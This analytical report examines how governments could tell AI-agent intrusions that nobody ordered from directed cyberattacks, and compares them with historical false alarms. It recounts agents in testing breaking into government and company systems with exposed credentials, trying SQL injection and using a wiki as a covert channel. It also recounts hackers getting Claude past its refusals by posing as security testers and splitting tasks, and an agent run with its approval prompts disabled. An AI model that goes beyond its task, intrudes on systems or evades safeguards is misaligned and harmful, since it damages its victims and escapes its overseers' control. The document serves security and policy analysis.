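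Kwon concluded that it is better to notify people early, even with partial information. He is probably right, but earlier notices will contain more errors. Between friendly parties, a correction is only embarrassing. Albanese responded to OpenAI's apology by calling the company constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, which relayed a Politico report. A government that already suspected a cover story would notice that the company had first denied the theft of credentials and only later admitted it.

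### American agencies and activity that nobody could place

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several American government websites in unexpected ways. Former officials had warned in August that agents could make unintended intrusions into government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

Agents took public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the SEC's credentials, reached non-public information or changed anything. Infobae's *Los agentes de OpenAI interfirieron sitios federales de Estados Unidos* (2026), drawing on The New York Times, reported that the SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information. At the Census Bureau, agents retrieved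 data using developers' credentials that they had found online. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* notes that the data was public but that the agents did not get it in the intended way. The Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, stressed that anyone could have seen the information.

Only the third case involved an attempted hack, and outside researchers found it. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research laboratory Transluce, reports that on 17 June, a day before the Medicare break-in, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website with civil rights data on schools. The site identifies each American state by a number. Over 40 seconds, the agents tried odd values for that number, such as 0, -1 and 999. They then entered "1 OR 1=1",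 an elementary form of SQL injection, in which a visitor types database code where the site expects ordinary data. Because 1 always equals 1, a badly protected database may treat every record as a match and return them all. The department's database did not, and the department later found no impact on its website or databases.

The researchers had none of OpenAI's internal records for these requests, but they inferred that the agents were probably taking a test of how well they could find obscure facts. The agents repeatedly requested figures on race-related bullying in four states for the 2017–18 school year. These requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of difficult search tasks from Google. The question asks which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment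 or bullying.

Without that match, the activity would have looked strange and possibly sinister. The requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch pages on demand, so the department's logs would probably have shown traffic from Portugal. An analyst might have wondered why someone hiding behind a foreign archive wanted data on racial bullying in four Southern states less than five months before the midterm elections, and could reasonably have suspected an influence campaign.

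The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was good but not conclusive. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of those fitted the test question. But anybody can download the question and add such a tag to a web request, so a spy could use both to pass for a wayward AI agent. OpenAI was still investigating the case when the department commented.

The evidence linking other incidents to OpenAI was weaker. In late May and early June, someone used the same Portuguese archive to send 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attempted attacks, which seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those of agents they had linked to the company. They also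 found aggressive but less serious probing of sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states. The Associated Press reported that some of this activity could not be clearly tied to OpenAI either. The researchers found no case in these datasets of agents obtaining non-public information.

Between 28 May and 18 June, agents probed government websites in Canada, the United States and Australia. The likely reason is that government websites hold many obscure statistics, which makes them useful to anyone writing hard search questions. But the three countries share intelligence closely, and if their officials had noticed the probes at the time and discussed them, they could easily have concluded that one adversary was testing the defences of an alliance.

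Even friendly leaders can make such incidents sound worse than the evidence suggests. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) paraphrases Albanese as saying, after he returned home, that agents had wrongfully accessed "classified information" in dozens of other cases. The American agencies described only public data, and Albanese himself had called even the Medicare portal's statistics non-sensitive. "Classified" may have been the reporter's word, but readers in another capital could not have known that.

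### India's warning about intrusions that no victim noticed

On 15 October India's national cyber-response agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory called *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* and rated it "Critical". It reported that AI companies had voluntarily disclosed several incidents in which their models, during research and testing, had gone beyond their tasks and entered the systems of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had detected the access, and they learned of it only because the companies reviewed their own records and disclosed what they found.

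CERT-In's advisory does not prove that AI agents entered Indian government networks. It refers to the victims as Indian organisations and, as quoted by Aryan in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, says the agents read "business records, including personal data and confidential material". This wording suggests companies but does not rule out a public body. ETV Bharat's headline, *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), referred to firms, while Aryan's referred to "Indian systems", which could include the state's.

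The advisory did not name the developers either. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* mentions public admissions by Anthropic and a September report that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a test, but neither disclosure gave the victims' locations. Google was not on the lists of such incidents that circulated in August, so the Gemini case supports the suspicion that some of the early gaps were due to a lack of searching.

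The agents got in with passwords and digital keys that the victims had left exposed, for example in public code repositories. CERT-In also observed agents rediscovering the same exposed credential and reusing it in separate operations. Investigators who saw repeated visits with one stolen key would normally suspect an intruder seeking long-term access, which is typical of espionage or preparation for sabotage. But the advisory's description is also compatible with separate test runs finding the same key independently.

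CERT-In covered these incidents in the same document as a campaign by criminals using freely available AI tools, and gave potential victims of either largely the same advice. They should remove exposed credentials, limit what each account can do and keep logs for at least 180 days, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026). After a confirmed intrusion, they should assume the whole system is compromised until a forensic examination clears it. CERT-In separately advised developers to restrict their agents' network access by technical means, not only by instructing the model.

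CERT-In's approach is sensible for an agency that protects networks, since an exposed password is dangerous whoever finds it. It also allowed the agency to warn the public without deciding what any developer had intended. A foreign ministry or a military command would soon have had to decide that if the agents had entered a power grid.

### How outsiders interpreted OpenAI's agents

Governments also form opinions about incidents outside their own networks. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message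 boards and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It called this the "wiki incident" and said that such events required more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

An American senator used harsher language in a letter of 9 September, which referred to the "German site hijacking" and a "rogue operation" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The senator also asked whether OpenAI had given METR and Redwood, which had investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, unrestricted access to its logs for the whole period. A rival government would have at least as much reason as the senator to question whether the investigators had seen enough to support their findings, and much less power than Congress to make an American company answer.

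A government might also find the wiki suspicious, because thousands of messages on an abandoned foreign website look rather like a covert channel where spies leave each other instructions. An analyst who called it that would be partly right, since the agents did use it to coordinate, but would be wrong to assume that a person had set up the channel.

Coverage by Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives a small indication of how a rival state's media presented the Australian case. Its report of 24 September used the word "unacceptable" in the headline but also carried Marles's assurance that the impact was minor. Xinhua did not suggest that Washington had any part in the breach. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to an agent in a Chinese ministry, because Xinhua was reporting on another country's statistics portal and the victim had already accepted the company's explanation.

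### Why the governments may have stayed calm

None of these governments publicly explained why it accepted that the intrusions were unordered, so the reasons have to be inferred.

Alliances may explain why governments responded calmly. The United States is Australia's main military ally, so the Australian government had little reason to suspect Washington of secretly using an AI company to look up spending on skin medicines. For the American agencies, the developer was a domestic company. But India has no defence treaty with the United States, and its agency, CERT-In, also responded with technical advice. This suggests that a calm response does not require a formal alliance, though India and the United States are on reasonably good terms and CERT-In did not identify the developers' home states.

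The low stakes must have helped too. Australia lost control of a server that held aggregate statistics, and most of the American data was already public. India's case was somewhat more serious because the agents read confidential business records, but the published findings include no damage to equipment or interruption of services. Even a close ally would have wanted more than an email if an agent had spent an hour inside its air defence network.

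Voluntary disclosure may have mattered most in Australia and India. The developer explained the intrusion when it first reported it, so officials never had to search for a culprit as Hugging Face did. Confessing to something the victim has not noticed also hurts a company, which makes the confession more believable. A spy agency would ordinarily have kept quiet. But a government that expected the victim to discover its operation soon might have the company confess first.

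The Education Department learned of the attempted hack from Transluce, not OpenAI, and still reacted calmly. But the attempt had failed, and the suspected developer was American, so the case cannot show how officials would respond to a successful intrusion that a foreign company had not admitted.

The timing also helped the governments. Albanese was angry that OpenAI had taken so long, but because of the delay, the agent had finished its work months before officials had to respond. They did not have to decide urgently whether to shut down a network or prepare for something worse.

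Finally, the explanation suited Australia's leaders. Albanese was in New York to argue for international safeguards on AI, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that his government used the breach to strengthen its case. An agent that had escaped its developer's control supported that case better than an American spying operation would have. Australia also wants investment in data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a large one near Sydney. These interests do not mean that Albanese was wrong to believe the company. But a government that wanted to rally its public against the United States would have an incentive to reject the explanation, and it could quote the same email from OpenAI as a confession.

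## Attacks on governments and utilities by people using AI agents

In the same week of July 2026 that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI agent was searching the servers of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Around the same time, other agents copied personnel records from Taiwan's government. People had sent the agents in both the Thai and Taiwanese cases. After cases like these, officials who find an agent in their network will probably assume first that someone sent it, so they could easily mistake a similar intrusion that nobody ordered for one that somebody did.

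### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that customers were using Claude to break into other organisations. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning victims, and two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers themselves chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of the 30.

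The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude's agents then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The agents needed a person's approval to exploit a weakness, use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or take data out.

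Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, but that person still decided whether the break-in would go ahead.

The agents often overstated what they had found and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check their claims. A victim government that recovered an agent's notes might also be misled into thinking the agent had taken control of a system it had never entered.

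Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state but published no evidence for that link. It also named no victims and left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security firms usually release so that others can check their own logs. Security researchers rightly criticised these omissions. Anthropic may have had strong evidence, since a developer can see its customers' accounts and everything they type. But China denied the accusation, and a third country judging the dispute would have had only Anthropic's word for it.

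Anthropic has conflicting interests here. It sells Claude to defenders, among other customers, and it argued in the same report that security teams should experiment with AI. But the report was also embarrassing, because Anthropic had to admit that hackers had used prompts to get Claude to attack governments.

### Tax records and a water utility in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown hacker used Claude to attack Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the campaign when it found the hacker's conversations with Claude publicly available online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. It said the hacker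 stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

Among the alleged victims, the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

The hacker claimed to have permission to look for security flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, which an honest tester would have no reason to do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks. The hacker wanted to collect as many government employees' identities as possible, but also asked Claude where else to look for them, which suggested to Gambit that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. Claude therefore had some influence on who the victims were, even though a person was in charge.

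Gambit did not identify the hacker but doubted that a foreign government was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI banned the hacker's accounts, which is good evidence that the activity took place. OpenAI said its models had refused the hacker's requests. Dragos, an American industrial security firm that helped Gambit, found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and written up the results in Spanish. Both statements could be true if the models refused some requests and complied with others. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention.

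Dragos concentrated on the Monterrey water utility and examined more than 350 files from that intrusion. Its paper *AI in the Breach* describes how the hacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server linking that network to the operational technology that runs the water and drainage system. The hacker had given it no background on industrial equipment, but Claude correctly identified the server as a gateway to such equipment, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It tried a long list of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the hacker got into the operational technology.

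The hacker directed this intrusion but apparently had no interest in pumps until Claude found the gateway. An engineer who saw repeated password attempts on that server would naturally have suspected planned sabotage. That would have been a reasonable reading of the agent's behaviour, but probably wrong about the hacker's original purpose, which was to steal identities.

Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that utilities need more monitoring. But it also wrote that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in any real attack, and that current models gave attackers no new industrial capabilities. These two findings deserve some trust because more alarming ones would have been better for its sales.

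### Taiwan and Thailand

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into the networks of an Asian government it did not name. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July with the help of AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

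Dream had recovered 1,395 of the attackers' working files. According to *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026), the files showed 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or methods. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, some from the justice ministry. They also established lasting access to a government web application. When a defence stopped them, they looked for another route without waiting for human instructions.

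Reports differ on whether the agents entered a nuclear safety agency's systems or only scanned them. Scanning is worrying, but entry would be much worse. Lagonsin wrote that the operation "moved into" the agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter reported only that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the attacker "expanded the operation" to these organisations, which could mean either. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

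It is also unclear who decided to target the nuclear agency. A person might have ordered it from the start, or the agents might have followed a connection from a system they had already entered, much as Claude did in Monterrey. A government worried about an invasion would interpret those two possibilities very differently.

The Taiwanese ministry said its investigation had identified the source of the attacks, but did not disclose it. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Dream's researchers found messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and suspected that the operators were connected to China. Dream did not attribute the campaign to a state or a known group. Simplified Chinese is a modest clue, since people elsewhere use it and anyone can have an AI model write it.

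Taiwan is under military pressure and its government is usually willing to blame Beijing for cyberattacks, but it publicly accused nobody of the AI-assisted intrusion involving its nuclear regulator. In January 2026, its National Security Bureau said that Chinese cyberattacks on key infrastructure had averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025, and that some had coincided with military drills. The ministry may have lacked proof this time, or it may have preferred not to reveal what it knew.

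The ministry's statement supports Dream's claim that agents took part in the attack, but gives no figures to confirm how much was stolen. The ministry also said that its own monitoring units detected the attacks, whereas the Financial Times credited Dream with detecting them first. Dream sells cyber defence to governments, and one of its executives used the case to argue that governments are not ready for autonomous AI. Its founders include Sebastian Kurz, a former chancellor of Austria.

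In the Thai case, the attacker carelessly left three folders of attack files open to anyone on a server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io, a company that sells tools for tracking hackers, found them between 9 and 13 July 2026. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes logs from an open-source agent called Hermes. The operator had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve dangerous commands. The agent examined the finance ministry's servers and listed folders that contained personnel records going back to 2012. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had copied the records.

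A person had clearly prepared the Thai operation. The files included stolen passwords, attack programs written for particular ministry systems, and a custom tool that maintained access and could stay inactive outside set hours. One password contained a Chinese word, and the operator had an account with a Chinese service for finding exposed systems. These traces suggest that the operator spoke Chinese, but do not show whether they worked for a government. Hunt.io and Diachenko notified the Thai authorities on 15 July.

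Hermes was also one of the two agent platforms used in the Taiwanese campaign, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Its use in both campaigns does not show that they are connected, because Hermes is among the most widely used agents that anyone can download.

### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

SecureWorld's headline called the attack in Taiwan "fully autonomous". Dream itself called it "near-autonomous", and the Taiwanese ministry described a hybrid of manual operations and agent-assisted attacks. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Reuters that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose whom to attack and give the agents an objective.

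They were partly talking about different things. An agent can carry out every step of an attack that a person ordered, or it can pick its own target while a person approves each step. The cases differ in how much the agent carried out itself and in who chose the target. The table includes the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who approved risky steps | Who did most of the work |
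|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign disclosed by Anthropic | People | People, at key points | Agents |
| Mexico | The hacker, sometimes with Claude's advice | Not clear | Claude |
| Taiwan | People at first; not clear for later targets | Often nobody | Agents, with some manual work |
| Thailand | The operator | Nobody, at least while the prompts were off | Agent and operator; the balance is not clear |
| Hugging Face | Agents | Nobody | Agents |

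People regularly approved the agents' actions in the 2025 campaign but rarely did so in the Taiwanese and Thai operations less than a year later. These few cases, run by different people, do not prove a trend. But if more attackers stop approving each step, defenders will lose a possible sign of human control, such as an agent repeatedly pausing before risky actions.

Thomas's point is the most important one for a target state, because a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether somebody chose it as a target. It cannot learn that from how much of the work software did. Commentators already discuss intrusions that someone ordered together with those that nobody ordered. For example, a Taipei Times editorial (2026) about the attack on Taiwan also mentioned the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had escaped their test environments.

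### Industrial controllers and the Minnesota water attacks

The United States and Iran have been at war since 28 February 2026, and American agencies have issued several warnings about attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and other machinery. The FBI and five other government bodies named Iran in their April warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

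On 19 August, five agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) issued another warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which did not identify the attackers. The attackers were using AI to write programs that could read and change data on controllers made by the German company Siemens, and they disguised these programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Their most frequent targets included factories, energy companies, water systems and chemical plants. The agencies described people using AI to write code, not an AI agent choosing its own steps inside a network.

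The agencies had seen attackers reading from and writing to controllers and offered three possible reasons: reconnaissance, testing their tools, or preparing to cause disruption later. From the overall pattern, they judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and developing their abilities so that they could disrupt infrastructure. That judgement may well be right, but the agencies made it without claiming to know the attackers' plans or publicly identifying a culprit.

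Three weeks earlier, between 26 and 28 July, attackers had gone beyond preparation and interfered with more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The FBI later confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump stopped and residents had to save water for a couple of hours while workers restored the flow by hand, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* Other places lost water pressure, suffered flooding or told residents to boil their water.

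No account of the Minnesota attacks reports that the attackers used AI. The attackers used simple methods against internet-exposed equipment that often had weak passwords or none, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The case is still useful because it shows how a government at war explained a physical attack when it had not confirmed who was responsible.

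American intelligence officials quickly suspected Iran, but they called this a preliminary assessment and warned that the hackers might be posing as Iranians to increase tension between the two countries. Former officials considered such a false flag unlikely (Volz and Londoño, 2026, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*). Tenable, a security firm investigating the attacks, said the pattern matched that of CyberAv3ngers, which the US government calls a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Tenable was careful not to attribute the attacks to anyone (Washington Examiner, *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems*).

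President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota's officials, calling them "grossly incompetent". Tim Walz, the state's Democratic governor, blamed Iran and accused Trump of knowing who was responsible. By mid-August, the US government had not officially named a culprit, and neither Iran nor any known Iranian group had claimed the attacks. One unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard.

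Trump's reaction made escalation less likely, whatever his reasons. It also shows that a leader's public explanation can differ from the one intelligence officials prefer. Another leader could ignore a cautious assessment to blame an enemy, which would be more dangerous if the assessment had said the intruder might be a company's stray agent.

A case in Britain may have been more serious. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that Iranian hackers had broken into a British power plant in July and that the plant had shut down for four days. The evidence that AI played a part is thin. The newsletter grouped the case with AI-assisted attacks, citing experts who told Axios that the same Iran-backed group was fairly likely to be behind the attacks on the British plant and on American controllers.

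### How directed and unordered intrusions compare

In the first hours of an intrusion, a defender would probably see much the same activity whether or not anyone had ordered it. Agents work quickly, pursue several routes at once and try another when one fails. They use exposed passwords and known flaws because those are the easiest ways in. In their August warning, the American agencies advised operators to watch for connections at odd hours, from unexpected countries and in patterns typical of automated software. An agent that entered a utility's network without being told to could show all of these signs.

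Identifying the model used in an attack would not establish who was behind it, as the campaign disclosed by Anthropic showed. Taiwanese researchers cited by the Center for AI Safety found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but some have used Claude Code and ChatGPT.

Even the agent's instructions could be ambiguous. In the Anthropic, Mexican and Taiwanese cases, the attackers told the models that the work was legitimate security testing. But many of the agents that broke into real companies without orders were taking genuine security tests. An investigator who recovered a few lines of instructions describing a security exercise would have to find out whether the exercise was real.

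Some differences between directed intruders and stray agents tend to appear later. Directed intruders often arrange to come back. The Thai operator had built a tool for this, and the hackers in Anthropic's case apparently handed their access to other teams. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also took passwords and control of servers, but they did so to get information that would help them in a test. What an intruder takes or looks for can also help tell the two apart. Thousands of personnel records are useful to a spy or a fraudster, while breaking into a server to look for spending on skin medicines is harder to explain as the work of either. This clue is imperfect, because a stray agent may copy anything that seems useful for its task, including passwords and private source code.

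Physical disruption is so far a clearer difference between these attacks and intrusions that nobody ordered. The attackers in Minnesota stopped pumps and locked operators out of their equipment, and no known unordered intrusion has done anything similar. But the Monterrey case shows that an agent can single out industrial equipment without being asked to look for it. If an agent got through a gateway to such equipment and sent a command by mistake, that difference would disappear.

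The best evidence of a directed intrusion is an order from a person to attack the target. In Mexico and Thailand, investigators found such orders because the attackers had left their files where strangers could read them. Professional spies would usually be more careful. They could also run an open-weight model on their own machines, so no developer would have a record of their instructions. The public cases therefore probably make directed intrusions look easier to recognise than they are.

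## Older intrusions and alarms that were misread

Governments had to interpret intrusions of unclear origin long before AI agents existed. For some of these cases, declassified files and tape recordings show what officials thought before they knew the origin, and how long they took to find it.

### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Iraq had closed several sites to United Nations weapons inspectors, and Washington was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the region. The government code-named the intrusions Solar Sunrise.

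Investigators had some reason to suspect Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified files, the timing fitted, the intruders seemed to be working methodically through military systems, and some of their traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of very few gateways into Iraq. The systems held no secrets, but the military used them for the logistics and accounting it needed to send troops to the Gulf.

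John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, later said that after about a week officials thought they were "probably" dealing with hackers, but the foreign link left them unsure. The Pentagon set up a crisis team and worked in 24-hour shifts, according to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. On 26 February, officials said publicly that they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the deployment, as Democracy Now! reported in *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998).

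The intruders were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum, who guided them. Investigators took about three weeks to find them. They had to trace the intrusion through computers at universities and private companies, and for each one they needed either the owner's consent or a court order. Harvard handed over its records on 13 February. The owner of another machine agreed to turn off automatic log trimming to preserve the evidence.

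The clues pointing to Iraq were real but weak. Anyone could have sent traffic through the Emirates. The choice of targets probably looked more deliberate than it was, because the intruders were exploiting a flaw in one version of an operating system, and their victims depended partly on where the military had installed it. The year before, officials had also taken part in Eligible Receiver, an exercise that featured a cyberattack with a presumed foreign sponsor, which may have primed them to suspect a foreign sponsor in this case.

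The intruders had caused no visible damage, so the investigators had time to keep looking. Michael Vatis credited the quick result to coordination between the agencies, but he ran the new FBI-based centre that coordinated them, so he was not a neutral judge. The wider crisis also eased on 23 February, when the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached a deal with Baghdad on inspections. It is therefore impossible to know how Washington would have treated the intrusions if it had gone to war that month with the culprits still at large.

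### The stray U-2 of October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace by mistake. This is probably the closest older equivalent of an intrusion that nobody ordered. The US Air Force had sent the pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests.

The northern lights prevented Maultsby from navigating by the stars. He crossed the Soviet border around noon Washington time, when he should have been landing in Alaska. According to the National Security Archive (2008), Soviet MiG fighters took off from two bases but could not shoot him down. The Americans sent up two fighters carrying nuclear warheads to escort him home. Maultsby spent about an hour and a quarter over Soviet territory, ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in Alaska.

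For much of this time, the United States had the information it needed to explain the flight, because the Air Force was following both Maultsby and the MiGs by listening to Soviet air defence communications. That ability was secret, so the Air Force could not share what it knew, even with the pilot. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara heard about the flight at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it crossed the border, and told President Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby's own commander had not known he was flying that day. Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word", according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*.

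Kennedy then decided to say nothing unless the Soviets publicised the incident, according to Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962). Secretary of State Dean Rusk expected them to make "a loud fuss", according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). If Soviet commanders had taken the U-2 for a scout ahead of a nuclear attack, they would have had no American explanation while deciding how to respond.

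The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about the flight the next day, in the same message in which he agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, he asked whether the flight was "a provocation". Both countries' forces were ready for combat, he wrote, and an intruding plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". The United States had long said that it kept nuclear bombers in the air, which made the mistake more plausible.

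Kennedy replied that afternoon, more than a day after the intrusion. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he blamed "a serious navigational error", said that the plane had carried no weapons or cameras, and expressed regret. He did not mention the nuclear-armed fighters. Bundy recorded in the *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 30* that McNamara had grounded all U-2s until the Air Force had a way to prevent such errors.

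### An excuse that had worked once before

Khrushchev was suspicious partly because he had heard a similar explanation two months earlier. On 30 August another U-2 had strayed over Sakhalin, an island in the Soviet far east. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes a transcript of a tape of Kennedy and his advisers working on their reply.

Rusk warned the group that if Khrushchev came to doubt Kennedy's word, it could hurt the handling of disputes over Berlin and Cuba. They therefore wanted a credible answer, and they had one for the border violation, since strong winds had blown the plane off course at night. Rusk's draft was less candid about the plane's mission, which it described as a weather and air-sampling flight. An adviser, Martin Hillenbrand, thought the Soviets would probably know that the air-sampling claim was false, so the group kept only the weather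 claim. Kennedy said, "we don't owe him the whole truth". According to the editors, the plane had evidently been collecting electronic intelligence along the Soviet border.

The reply was accurate about the accident but misleading about the purpose of the flight. Even the people drafting it were puzzled. "I don't understand how this damn thing happened," said McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser.

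Khrushchev wrote in October that he had accepted the August explanation because the weather really had been poor. But he now argued that no storm could have carried an American plane across the border if its commanders had not ordered it to fly nearby, and he concluded that the Pentagon knew what it was doing. He was wrong if he meant that somebody had ordered the October intrusion. But American commanders did bear some responsibility, because they had kept sending planes close to the Soviet border after one had already crossed it.

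A government could apply the same reasoning to an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic have each admitted to several intrusions that nobody ordered, and each one makes the next harder to treat as bad luck. Even a government that believed nobody had ordered an agent into its ministry could ask why the company was still running agents that did such things. If it also learned that the company had been evasive about the agent's task, it might stop believing that the intrusion was an accident.

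Very little is known about how Soviet officers interpreted Maultsby's flight while it was happening. They did try to intercept him, and their failure may have mattered more than anyone's good judgement. Khrushchev also had strong reasons to settle the crisis that weekend, whereas a leader who wanted to escalate could have used the flight as a pretext.

### Two Soviet decisions in September 1983

Twenty-one years later, Soviet fighters did catch an aircraft that had strayed across the border. On 1 September 1983, a Korean Air Lines passenger jet flying from Alaska to Seoul went off course because its crew had used the autopilot incorrectly. An American spy plane was in the same area, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, Soviet radar operators lost track of the spy plane and picked up the airliner when the two crossed paths. The fighter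 pilot who followed the jet reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took them as a sign that it might be a civilian plane. He was ordered to fire and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

The Soviet controllers correctly believed that an American spy plane had been nearby, but they mistook the plane they were now following for it and did not reconsider when the pilot gave them reason to.

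Less than four weeks later, on 26 September, another Soviet officer correctly judged an alarm to be false. A satellite warning system indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He also thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. Sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors.

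Petrov could check whether the warning made sense as an attack, and it did not. Using that test on an AI agent in a power grid would work less well, because the agent's first steps would resemble a saboteur's.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was bigger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and to Russian radar operators it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. The Russians considered whether a single missile might be meant to explode high in the air and blind their radars before a larger attack.

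Norway's foreign ministry had sent Russia a letter about the launch on 21 December 1994, giving the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall, and a window from 15 January to 10 February. The letter did not reach the radar operators. Chatham House found conflicting accounts of why. In one, the Russian foreign ministry made an error, and in another, the letter got lost in the post. According to EUCOM, the US military command in Europe, the American commander there knew about the launch and that Russia had received notice.

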